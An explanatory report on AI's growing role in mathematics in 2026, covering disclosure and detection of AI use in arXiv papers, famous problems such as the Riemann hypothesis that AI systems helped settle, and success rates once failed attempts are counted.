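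Different definitions probably explain part of the difference. De Bie excluded only language, typesetting and figures, so he could count a paper as using AI for mathematics if it used AI to program a calculation or search the literature. The larger study would call those uses non-substantive. That would explain why 87% of the AI users in his sample had used it for mathematics, compared with 58% in August. But it can't explain why 40% of the papers in his sample disclosed some use of AI, compared with 24% in August, so disclosure does seem to have jumped within a few weeks.

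The true share in De Bie's sample is 35% if none of the 85 papers without a statement had authors who used AI for the mathematics, and 91% if all of them did. Among the 67 papers with a statement, the share is 79%, but this figure can't be applied to the other 85 because authors who used no AI often see no reason to say so. De Bie had to persuade some of his correspondents that "no AI" was worth stating.

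Quanta Magazine's figure of about half, from 24 November, also draws on Epoch's data. It most likely continues the series that stood at 25% in August, and so includes papers in which AI only tidied the prose. If the mix of uses had not changed since August, about 12% of November's papers would credit AI with a substantial contribution by Epoch's standard, and about 29% would report substantive use by the looser one. These conversions are rough guesses, since the mix was already shifting towards mathematics before August.

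### Are AI papers replacing other papers?

As the AI share rose between March and July, the number of papers that disclosed no substantive mathematical work by AI also grew. The last column of the monthly table, which subtracts papers with substantive AI use from the total, rose from 5,192 to 5,994, an increase of 802 papers or 15%. Papers with substantive use rose by 397 over the same months, accounting for a third of the total growth.

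This does not show that people did more mathematics without AI. July's 5,994 papers include 491 whose authors disclosed AI help with language, code or references, which can get a paper finished sooner. The rest rose about 10%, from 5,015 in March to 5,503 in July, and were slightly fewer in July than in June. The 5,994 also include any papers whose authors used AI for the mathematics and didn't mention it. If July had about 800 more of these than March, work without AI did not increase. That would be about 13% of the 5,994, which is a lot but possible.

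The calendar also affects the comparison between March and July, because July had one more weekday this year and submissions vary with the academic year. Comparing July with July 2025 would be better, but the study starts in March.

Contaldi's monthly count of mathematics papers more than doubled between September 2025 and September 2026, to 8,203. If De Bie's 35% held for all the papers of the later month, about 5,300 would remain without disclosed AI mathematics, compared with the 4,200 or so expected from growth at the earlier pace. Two categories are a shaky basis for this estimate, but the surplus of 1,100 papers is large enough to need explaining. The number of mathematicians can't have grown by a quarter in a year, so I would look first to undisclosed AI use and faster writing.

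### Why authors stay silent

In other fields, disclosure can fall far short of actual AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that Peking University researchers examined more than 75,000 scientific papers from 2023 onwards and found 76 that disclosed AI writing tools, about one in 40 of the papers they suspected, even though 70% of the journals had rules on the matter. In astronomy, a study of unusually frequent words estimated that language models had helped with more than half of recent papers, but only a tiny fraction disclosed it. In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (2026), the blogger telescoper, who edits an astrophysics journal, adds that in his experience researchers who declare AI use also understate it.

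Mathematicians have their own reasons for not disclosing their use of AI. *The Disclosure Tax*, an essay on the website of Washington University's mathematics department, describes colleagues who use AI daily and recommend it to others, but hesitate to mention it in their papers. Nobody rewards them for disclosing it, and a sceptical referee may hold it against them. They also fear that readers will take "AI helped to carry this out" to mean "AI had the ideas", which is damaging in a subject where reputations rest on ideas. If everyone disclosed, it would be about as risky to their reputations as citing a software package, but those who disclose first risk more.

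Some authors think their use of AI is nobody else's business. Mathematicians don't normally report which algebra software checked a calculation or which colleague made a useful remark, and a proof is right or wrong regardless of where it came from. That is a fair argument about correctness, but it doesn't help anyone work out who is producing the mathematics or whom to credit for it.

Johannes Schmitt, who helped draft the Leiden declaration, told Quanta Magazine about less innocent cases, in which authors publish long technical manuscripts outside their main area, with the usual signs of bad AI writing and no mention of AI. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls covert use of AI to escape criticism from peers a scenario "to be avoided at all costs".

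More authors disclose their use of AI when they are asked or required to. De Bie got 33 replies to his emails, and several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision, though others refused to name the model they had used. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) reports statements in 40% and 64% of papers at two computer-science conferences with disclosure policies. The most common disclosures were about polishing text and editing code, but the researchers surveyed thought it more important to disclose help with hypotheses or research design. If mathematicians behave the same way, disclosures will show the minor uses more reliably than the major ones. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) therefore calls for journals and conferences to require detailed statements.

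### What detectors add

General AI detectors do badly on mathematics, so they are a poor substitute for disclosure by authors. They mostly pick up habits of wording, and a proof leaves less room for those than an essay does. Extracting the text from a PDF also garbles the formulas. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, tested Pangram 4, a leading commercial detector that caught over 99% of AI text in its developer's own evaluation. It recognised 32% of proofs by the strongest models when given text from PDFs.

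They then built detectors for mathematics. They took proofs and ordinary paragraphs from papers written between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They removed one passage at a time and had one of 15 language models write a replacement after reading the rest of the paper. This gave them about 47,000 pairs of proofs, one human and one AI, of the same statement in the same context. A detector that reads LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset papers, caught 94% of the proofs by the strongest models while wrongly flagging one human passage in a thousand.

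Huang and colleagues applied this detector to arXiv with a stricter threshold, choosing one proof and one paragraph at random from each sampled paper. In August 2026 it flagged 17.6% of the proofs and 23.1% of the paragraphs in mathematics. Before 2023 both figures were essentially zero. It flagged only 0.008% of proofs from 2018, 2019 and 2021, so false alarms can't explain the rise.

The 17.6% is well above the 9.9% of August's papers whose authors disclosed AI help with a proof. Some authors must have left out AI's help, or described an AI-written proof as help with language. But the detector identifies who wrote the text, which isn't always who found the argument. It may flag a proof that a mathematician found and a model wrote up, and it will probably miss one that a model found and a mathematician rewrote by hand. The first error raises the estimate of AI's share and the second lowers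 it, and nobody knows how large either is.

The detector can't reliably tell text that AI polished from text that AI generated. A later version with a separate category for polished text put at most 1.1% of passages from recent arXiv papers in that category in any month, and up to 31.1% in the category for generated text. This result surprised the detector's developers and suggests that people who use AI for their writing tend to have it generate text rather than polish their own. However, the polished examples used for training may not resemble how authors really use AI to polish.

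The detector also checks only one proof per paper. If AI wrote one of a paper's ten proofs, the chance of checking that one is 10%, so the share of papers with at least one AI-written proof is higher than 17.6%. Proofs by new models are also harder to detect. When the developers left a model's proofs out of the training data, the detection rate of a smaller version of the LaTeX detector fell by 11 percentage points.

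In August, 24% of papers disclosed AI use and 23% of paragraphs looked AI-written, but the two measures may be picking out mostly different papers. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) compared disclosure and detection on the same economics working papers and found little overlap. Only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use had AI-style prose, and only about one in eight of those with AI-style prose disclosed AI use. If the overlap in mathematics were as small, the two groups together would cover about 44% of August's papers. This figure is only an illustration, because the 24% counts papers and the 23% counts paragraphs, but it shows how much either measure could miss.

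### Papers that cost little to write

Even a perfect count of papers could exaggerate AI's part in mathematics if AI mainly makes small results easier to publish. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes editorial boards inundated with AI-written papers.

Papers with substantive AI use are somewhat shorter than average, at about 94,000 characters against 106,000 for all mathematics papers, and they cite 22 references instead of 26. The difference in length is modest, and short papers can be excellent. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026), an economist's analysis of arXiv published in June, found no sign that papers contained more theorems or lemmas than before. It also found that output per author had grown since ChatGPT appeared, but mostly because teams had become larger. Its data end before the months of steepest growth,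 so they don't show what happened in the summer.

The disclosed papers don't appear to come mainly from a few people posting dozens of machine-made papers each, which would badly distort the share. Of the 2,764 authors with substantive AI use, 84% appear on one paper, 11% on two, and the most prolific on 20. However, authors who mass-produce papers with AI may be the least likely to disclose its use.

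arXiv's limits provide another hint. It can now suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output such as invented references, as CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. Yet October, the first month of the cap on papers per submitter, brought a record 42,152 submissions across all subjects, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A cap on individuals does little to slow growth that comes from a great many people each posting slightly more.

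## Which famous problems did AI settle in 2026, and what did people contribute?

Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled at least seven problems that mathematicians had discussed by name for decades. Human contributions ranged from choosing the problem and writing a prompt to a specialist guiding the system for six weeks. The evidence about these contributions is uneven because OpenAI and Anthropic ran several of the searches on internal models, and much of what outsiders know comes from the companies or from participants.

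### The unit distance conjecture (May)

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs. A suitably scaled square grid gives more, about n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. That grows faster than n, but more slowly than n^1.01 or any other fixed power of n with an exponent above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could match the growth of such a power.

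On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model found a way to build ever larger sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, where ε is a fixed number above zero.

Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The model generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. A group of mathematicians gave a shorter and somewhat more general version of the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). All of this human work came before or after the search, so the disproof counts as an autonomous result, the bottom row of the scale.

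Lean has since confirmed most of it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line formalization that assumes two theorems without proving them. A separate formalization of about 33,000 lines assumes the same two. Both are standard theorems from the 1960s, so this gap is small.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the OpenAI model's solution the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself, as quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, called it a milestone. Quanta Magazine reports that he later pointed out that the model had used some highly non-trivial mathematics by people, though he didn't think any of them should get credit for the solution. Every result below, however autonomous, also draws on theorems that people developed over centuries.

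### The Jacobian conjecture (July)

A polynomial map sends a point, say (x, y, z), to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes volume near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never flattens anything, so one can undo it near any point. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, states that a single polynomial map then undoes it everywhere.

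Anyone with algebra software can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by multiplying out the Jacobian determinant, seeing that it is constant, and confirming that two different points land in the same place. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A brief social media post announced the result, and Melissa Lee's article about it in The Conversation took its title, "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx", from that post. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites Lee's article.

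The human contribution is harder to establish here than for the unit distance problem. Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model, but a finished counterexample doesn't show how it was found, so we cannot tell from it how much he guided the model, if at all.

### Navier–Stokes (September and November)

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water, air and other fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow in three dimensions that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium problems, each with a prize of $1 million. The official problem has four versions. Two require a proof that flows stay smooth, and two require an example of a flow that breaks down, possibly with an outside force pushing on the fluid.

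OpenAI announced a solution to one version of the problem on 8 September. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises the company's account, in which groups of agents explored different versions of the problem and Codex pooled their insights. The search also reused an intermediate result about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. The successful group ran roughly 10,000 agents at once and took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution, or about a century of machine time if all the agents worked throughout. Formalizing and checking the solution in Lean took another 17 hours.

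On that account, people built and ran the system but supplied no ideas, though a dispute over credit makes this uncertain. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), their work followed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun, and it also relied on Lean. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Codex in private sessions, and Buckmaster publicly questioned whether those sessions had informed OpenAI's work. If they had, the proof drew on unpublished human ideas and was not "autonomous".

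On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). It was probably a guided proof, given how the two had worked earlier. It would have been the mathematical news of the year if Alpöge had not released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

### A zero-free strip and the Exponential Time Hypothesis (October)

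October's first big result concerned the Riemann zeta function. For a number s larger than 1, the function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and a standard method extends it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The places where it equals zero control the distribution of the primes. Each zero adds a ripple to the number of primes up to x, and the zero's real part determines how fast the ripple grows. A zero with real part 0.9 produces errors of around x^0.9.

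Mathematicians had long known that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real parts strictly between 0 and 1, but they could not rule out zeros whose real parts came closer and closer to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states that some strip of fixed width next to 1 contains no zeros. Quanta Magazine reported in October that an OpenAI paper had proved it. Shepherd writes that in the same month OpenAI announced a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of relatives of the zeta function extremely close to 1, do not exist.

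An OpenAI spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that one of these papers names no human authors because it was the work of "everyone at OpenAI", which doesn't clarify what individuals did. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the hundreds of results the company released that month came from a single prompt, so the zero-free strip was probably an autonomous result too.

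The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from theoretical computer science, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. Better methods replace the 2 with a smaller number, but the hypothesis was that the time always grows exponentially with n. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

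On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a Lean proof. It gives an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm can still be far too slow to be practical, and it leaves open whether P equals NP. People contributed mainly afterwards. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and states that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Two companies found refutations within weeks of each other, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

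### The Riemann hypothesis (November)

The Riemann hypothesis goes much further than the zero-free strip, stating that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from harmless ones at the negative even numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can be from its expected value. There are about 2.2 billion billion primes below 10^20, and the usual formula misses the exact number by about 223 million. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes below x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 10 billion when x is 10^20.

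In August, Anthropic published the results of asking Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and delegated the vetting to 60 subordinate agents. According to Scientific American, people did little more than offer encouragement such as "keep going". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but in the process it raised the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied how the argument related to earlier work. The number theorist James Maynard saw no way to reach the full hypothesis with these methods. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not rule out exceptions, because infinitely many zeros can still make up 0% of the total.

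The successful attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis took 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives these dates and reproduces much of Alpöge's announcement. Alpöge, a mathematician, started from an argument in OpenAI's release and built on it with Claude, another company's model.

The OpenAI argument resembled a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To show that a certain equation has few solutions, Stepanov built an auxiliary polynomial with a zero of multiplicity *m* at every solution, meaning that each of these zeros counts *m* times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted this way, so the equation has at most D/*m* solutions, and a larger *m* gives a better bound.

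Mathematicians can show that a polynomial vanishes many times at a point by differentiating it. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, which had blocked progress toward the original hypothesis. Alpöge writes that he had two quite different ideas that worked together in a toy setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. There they considered chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries, and each lift in the chain plays the role of one extra degree of multiplicity. Claude proposed using a chain of length √X to study the primes up to X, which means a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

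From about this point, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits he has little mastery of some of the theory used in the later steps. He chose the problem, supplied the first ideas and set the direction, while Claude found decisive steps and did most of the technical work. On the scale of AI roles, this is a guided proof, though the work was unevenly divided.

It is also one participant's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Quanta Magazine agrees that the result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps the best person at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't tell how much of this comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power. The failed August attempt doesn't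 show which mattered more either, because by October Alpöge may have had a stronger model and certainly had OpenAI's new argument.

**How the proof goes.** *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into three steps.

1. *Bound the primes from above.* The first step takes a weighted sum over the primes up to x, subtracts its expected value, and shows that the remainder is at most x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. The bound holds throughout certain long stretches of numbers, from Y to Y^(3/2), and such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. This is where the chains of theta lifts come in, and it contains nearly all of the difficulty.
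2. *Rule out zeros to the right of the line.* A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would add a ripple of size x^0.6. Roughly speaking, the ripple would have to break the bound somewhere in one of those stretches, so no such zero exists.
3. *Reflect.* The zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the line. If there are none on the right, there are none on the left, and they all lie on the line.

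The same argument covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37 and so on. Alpöge had therefore also proved the *generalized* Riemann hypothesis for these functions.

**Checking 17 million lines.** Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean code and a four-page note. A day later the Lean community certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

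- The formal statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent programs compared the final theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
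- The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

Some mathematicians repeated the checks on their own machines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports using computers at the University of Waterloo to compile all 175,187 files and replay them through the kernel. A second kernel then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas on which the main theorems depend. Neither kernel found an error. According to Williams, the proof could be wrong only if all of the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time.

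In November, almost nobody could follow the argument. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Another number theorist, Filippo Nuccio, estimated that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

People and AI systems began to shorten it immediately. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also made a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks, and six kernels accepted it.

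There is still no proof that a specialist can read from start to finish. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen numbered assumptions, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a much shorter derivation. Holtz states in the abstract that it does not derive one arithmetic bound that is part of the hard first step. Both documents explain how the hypothesis follows from the hard part, but a reader still has to turn to Lean for that part itself.

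### Linear programming (November)

Linear programming is the problem of finding the best values for a set of quantities under simple constraints. One example is finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. Airlines and factories solve such problems every day. The known fast algorithms have a theoretical weakness, which is that their guaranteed number of steps depends on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. A *strongly polynomial* algorithm would need a number of steps that depends only on the number of quantities and constraints.

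On 24 November OpenAI released an AI solution that gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Its AI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that any corner of a high-dimensional solid can be reached from any other along a fairly short path of edges. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts called these the two big open problems of her field. The proof checker Lean verified the disproof. If OpenAI worked as it had in October, people chose the problems and wrote the prompts, and the AI solved both on its own.

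### What people proved without AI

The year's most prominent human rival to these results is an unfinished proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo. Ravi Vakil posted the 940-page draft hours after Alpöge's announcement. Williams reports that Masullo wrote it without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Within hours of the posting, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft, and Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. Persiflage thought posting it was a mistake because Vakil is president of the American Mathematical Society, which made it look like an endorsement, and because it let the press write about a battle between humans and machines.

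Two human proofs of comparable fame came slightly earlier. Dennis Gaitsgory, Sam Raskin and their colleagues proved the geometric Langlands conjecture in 2024, and Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl posted a proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in February 2025. People may have achieved something similar in 2026, but specialists can need a year or more to accept a long human proof, whereas the Lean community certified Alpöge's proof in a day. Some human results from 2026 will only become famous in 2027 or 2028.

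It is also hard to find results that are certainly free of AI, because so many papers don't say whether it was used. Lists of solved problems record only the last step, so they leave out earlier human advances such as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme, which led towards a Navier–Stokes solution.

Judging by famous problems also favours AI, because companies that want attention choose them, while most mathematicians work on questions that few outsiders have heard of. AI-assisted work was clearly ahead on old, famous problems in 2026, but the evidence doesn't show who was ahead in the rest of mathematics.

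The table places each result on the scale of AI roles.

| Problem | Month | Outcome | AI role | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | May | Disproved | Autonomous result | Ran the model, then checked and simplified the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture, three or more dimensions | July | Disproved | Guided proof or autonomous result | Alpöge worked with the model; his share is unclear |
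| Navier–Stokes, one version | September | Solved | Autonomous result, but disputed | Built the system; may have supplied ideas unknowingly |
| Navier–Stokes, stronger solution | November | Solved | Probably guided proof | Buckmaster and Alpöge pursued an existing human programme |
| Zero-free strip for the zeta function | October | Proved | Probably autonomous result | Probably only a prompt |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | October | Refuted | Autonomous result | Simplified the proof within days |
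| Riemann hypothesis | November | Proved | Guided proof | Alpöge supplied first ideas and direction; others checked and shortened the proof |
| Strongly polynomial linear programming | November | Algorithm found | Probably autonomous result | Probably only a prompt |

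## How often does AI succeed when failures are counted?

A *success rate* is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted. Reports of the famous results of 2026 give only the number solved. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems. Ten solutions would be a success rate of 83% if the company's model had attempted 12 problems, but 1% if it had attempted 1,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't mentioned how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

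Several tests count failures. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the best AI systems solved about 3% of a set of hard, important open problems and roughly 30% to 50% of more obscure ones.

### The Erdős problems

The problems that Paul Erdős left behind have become an informal benchmark for AI in mathematics. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began cataloguing them in 2023. On 1 September 2026 his catalogue contained 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The other 565 don't measure AI's ability, because they include all the problems that people have solved since Erdős posed the first of them.

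A count of problems solved by AI will overstate how much new mathematics it has produced if it includes solutions that AI only found in the literature. OpenAI researchers once claimed or suggested that GPT-5 had solved open problems, but The Decoder reported that the model had only found known results. Finding a forgotten proof is still useful, and Terence Tao saw literature search as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

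The problems also vary widely in difficulty. Many never attracted much attention, and people or AI solved them with modest effort. Mathematicians have studied others for decades, and some have become central to subfields. Bloom estimated that by August 2026 AI had solved roughly three to five Erdős problems that were both significant and difficult. A longer list of AI solutions could therefore come from easy problems that people had neglected.

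Nobody can reconstruct the number of failures, because anyone with a chatbot can try an Erdős problem and few people report their failures. Suppose 500 people each try ten problems and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The five solutions appear online, while the 4,995 failed attempts go unreported. Epoch AI adds that the most impressive solutions have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

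### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

OpenAI's release of 6 October included the number of problems attempted. TechSpot reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) that the company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the 722 resulting manuscripts into 372 groups. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

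*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42%. The success rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a success.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
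| Any result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |
| A full solution with a complete Lean proof | between 19 and 156 | 0.5% to 3.9% |

The bottom row is a range because the percentages don't show how many of the Lean proofs belong to full solutions. A Lean proof can be complete and still cover only a special case. If Lean proofs were equally common among full and partial solutions, the strictest rate would be about 2.5%.

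The 5.9% is the most useful single figure. A missing Lean proof doesn't mean that an argument is wrong, and OpenAI promised to add more formalizations as it obtained them, so the figures in the lower rows should rise over time. But when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the existing Lean statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The 17 withdrawn or repaired manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. Even if each withdrawal removed a whole problem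 from the count, the loosest rate would fall only from 9.3% to 9.2%.

But that was after four days of reading, and errors in such a release can spread from one paper to another. One of its most striking papers shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results in the same release. A mistake in either would leave a gap in the proof, just as the sign error invalidated two papers besides the one it appeared in.

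Counting failures makes the release look much more expensive. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. But the model attempted about 11 problems for every result it produced. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each result cost between $1,100 and $11,000. Failed attempts may well have used more, since a model that has found a proof can stop. At least one famous result, the zero-free strip for the zeta function, came from outside the standard procedure.

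AI succeeded more often on the most important problems than it did overall. The release has results on 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as most important. Even if all 500 were among the 4,000, the success rate on them was 18%, about twice the overall rate. OpenAI may have tried harder on these problems, or importance may have little to do with how difficult a problem is for AI.

An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, according to Leech and colleagues. The later rate could be lower even if the model didn't get worse, because a company should succeed more often when it picks a few promising problems than when it tries thousands. Outsiders can't repeat either test, because the model is not public and only ten of October's results come with the prompts. They therefore have to trust the company for the figure of 4,000.

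### Problems that someone has already solved

An AI system can fail on an open problem because no one could solve it. First Proof, a project by a group of research mathematicians, rules out this explanation by using problems that have known but unpublished proofs. The organisers collect these problems from their contributors' own research. Most resemble the lemmas that a mathematician might give a talented graduate student, and the organisers wanted them to require some originality.

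The first batch of ten problems appeared in February 2026, and the organisers called it an informal experiment. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten with limited supervision. For some problems, people picked the best of the model's attempts. This makes it hard to work out the model's own success rate, because telling a correct proof from a plausible wrong one is a large part of the work.

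In the second batch, from June, the organisers ran the systems themselves, testing ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three harnesses on ten new problems. Experts refereed and graded the solutions. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system.

The 70% combines the results of four systems, so the best single system may have done much worse. Four systems could solve seven problems between them even if none solved more than two. The test also had only ten problems. If they were a random sample of such lemmas, a score of seven would be compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 89%.

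The score omits some of what the referees reported. In three problems, a system's argument differed from the known one, which is good evidence that it had not simply found the proof somewhere. In several solutions, the systems credited earlier work so poorly that the organisers would have called it plagiarism in a human submission. A correct proof with that defect would still pass the test, though it would not be acceptable as a paper.

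### Conjectures from ordinary papers

Jenne and colleagues built OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026, to see how AI does on conjectures that nobody had picked for a test. A June snapshot held 3,030 that a language model had labelled open. The researchers dropped those from papers whose main subject wasn't mathematics or that fell outside the intended dates, and a stronger model removed more that looked settled, which left 1,924. The researchers then drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures wouldn't count for more.

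Each conjecture went through up to three passes, with a stronger model each time. In the first pass, the model received the full paper, could search the web, and had to return a proof, a counterexample or the verdict "unresolved". It was told that a flawed proof was far worse than admitting failure. In later passes, the model received the failed attempts as notes and had no web access.

| Pass | Model | Conjectures attempted | Counterexamples | Proofs | Share with a proposed solution | Median cost |
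|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 41% | $0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 22% | $0.41 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 18% | $1.71 |

The models proposed solutions to 125 of the 200 conjectures, or 62.5%. A new instance of the same model then reviewed each solution and accepted 84% of them, about 105, which is just over half of the sample. If the median costs are typical, the three passes cost about $400 in total, or $4 for each accepted solution, counting the failed attempts.

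Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates of newly solved open problems, partly because each model reviewed its own work and may have missed its own mistakes. If the reviewer caught only half of the wrong solutions, it would have let through another 20 besides the 20 it rejected, and the success rate would fall from 52% to about 42%.

A bigger problem is that many solutions were barely worth having. The researchers asked a model to place each accepted counterexample on a four-step scale:

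- *Off-the-shelf*: an example that any specialist would have on a list of things to try.
- *Standard construction*: a routine modification of such an example.
- *Nontrivial modification*: known ingredients, combined through a choice that isn't obvious.
- *Genuinely novel*: an object that doesn't reduce to known ingredients.

In the first two passes, about 60% of the accepted counterexamples were off-the-shelf and the rest were standard constructions. A specialist could have refuted about 30 conjectures, or roughly one in seven of the sample, with an off-the-shelf example.

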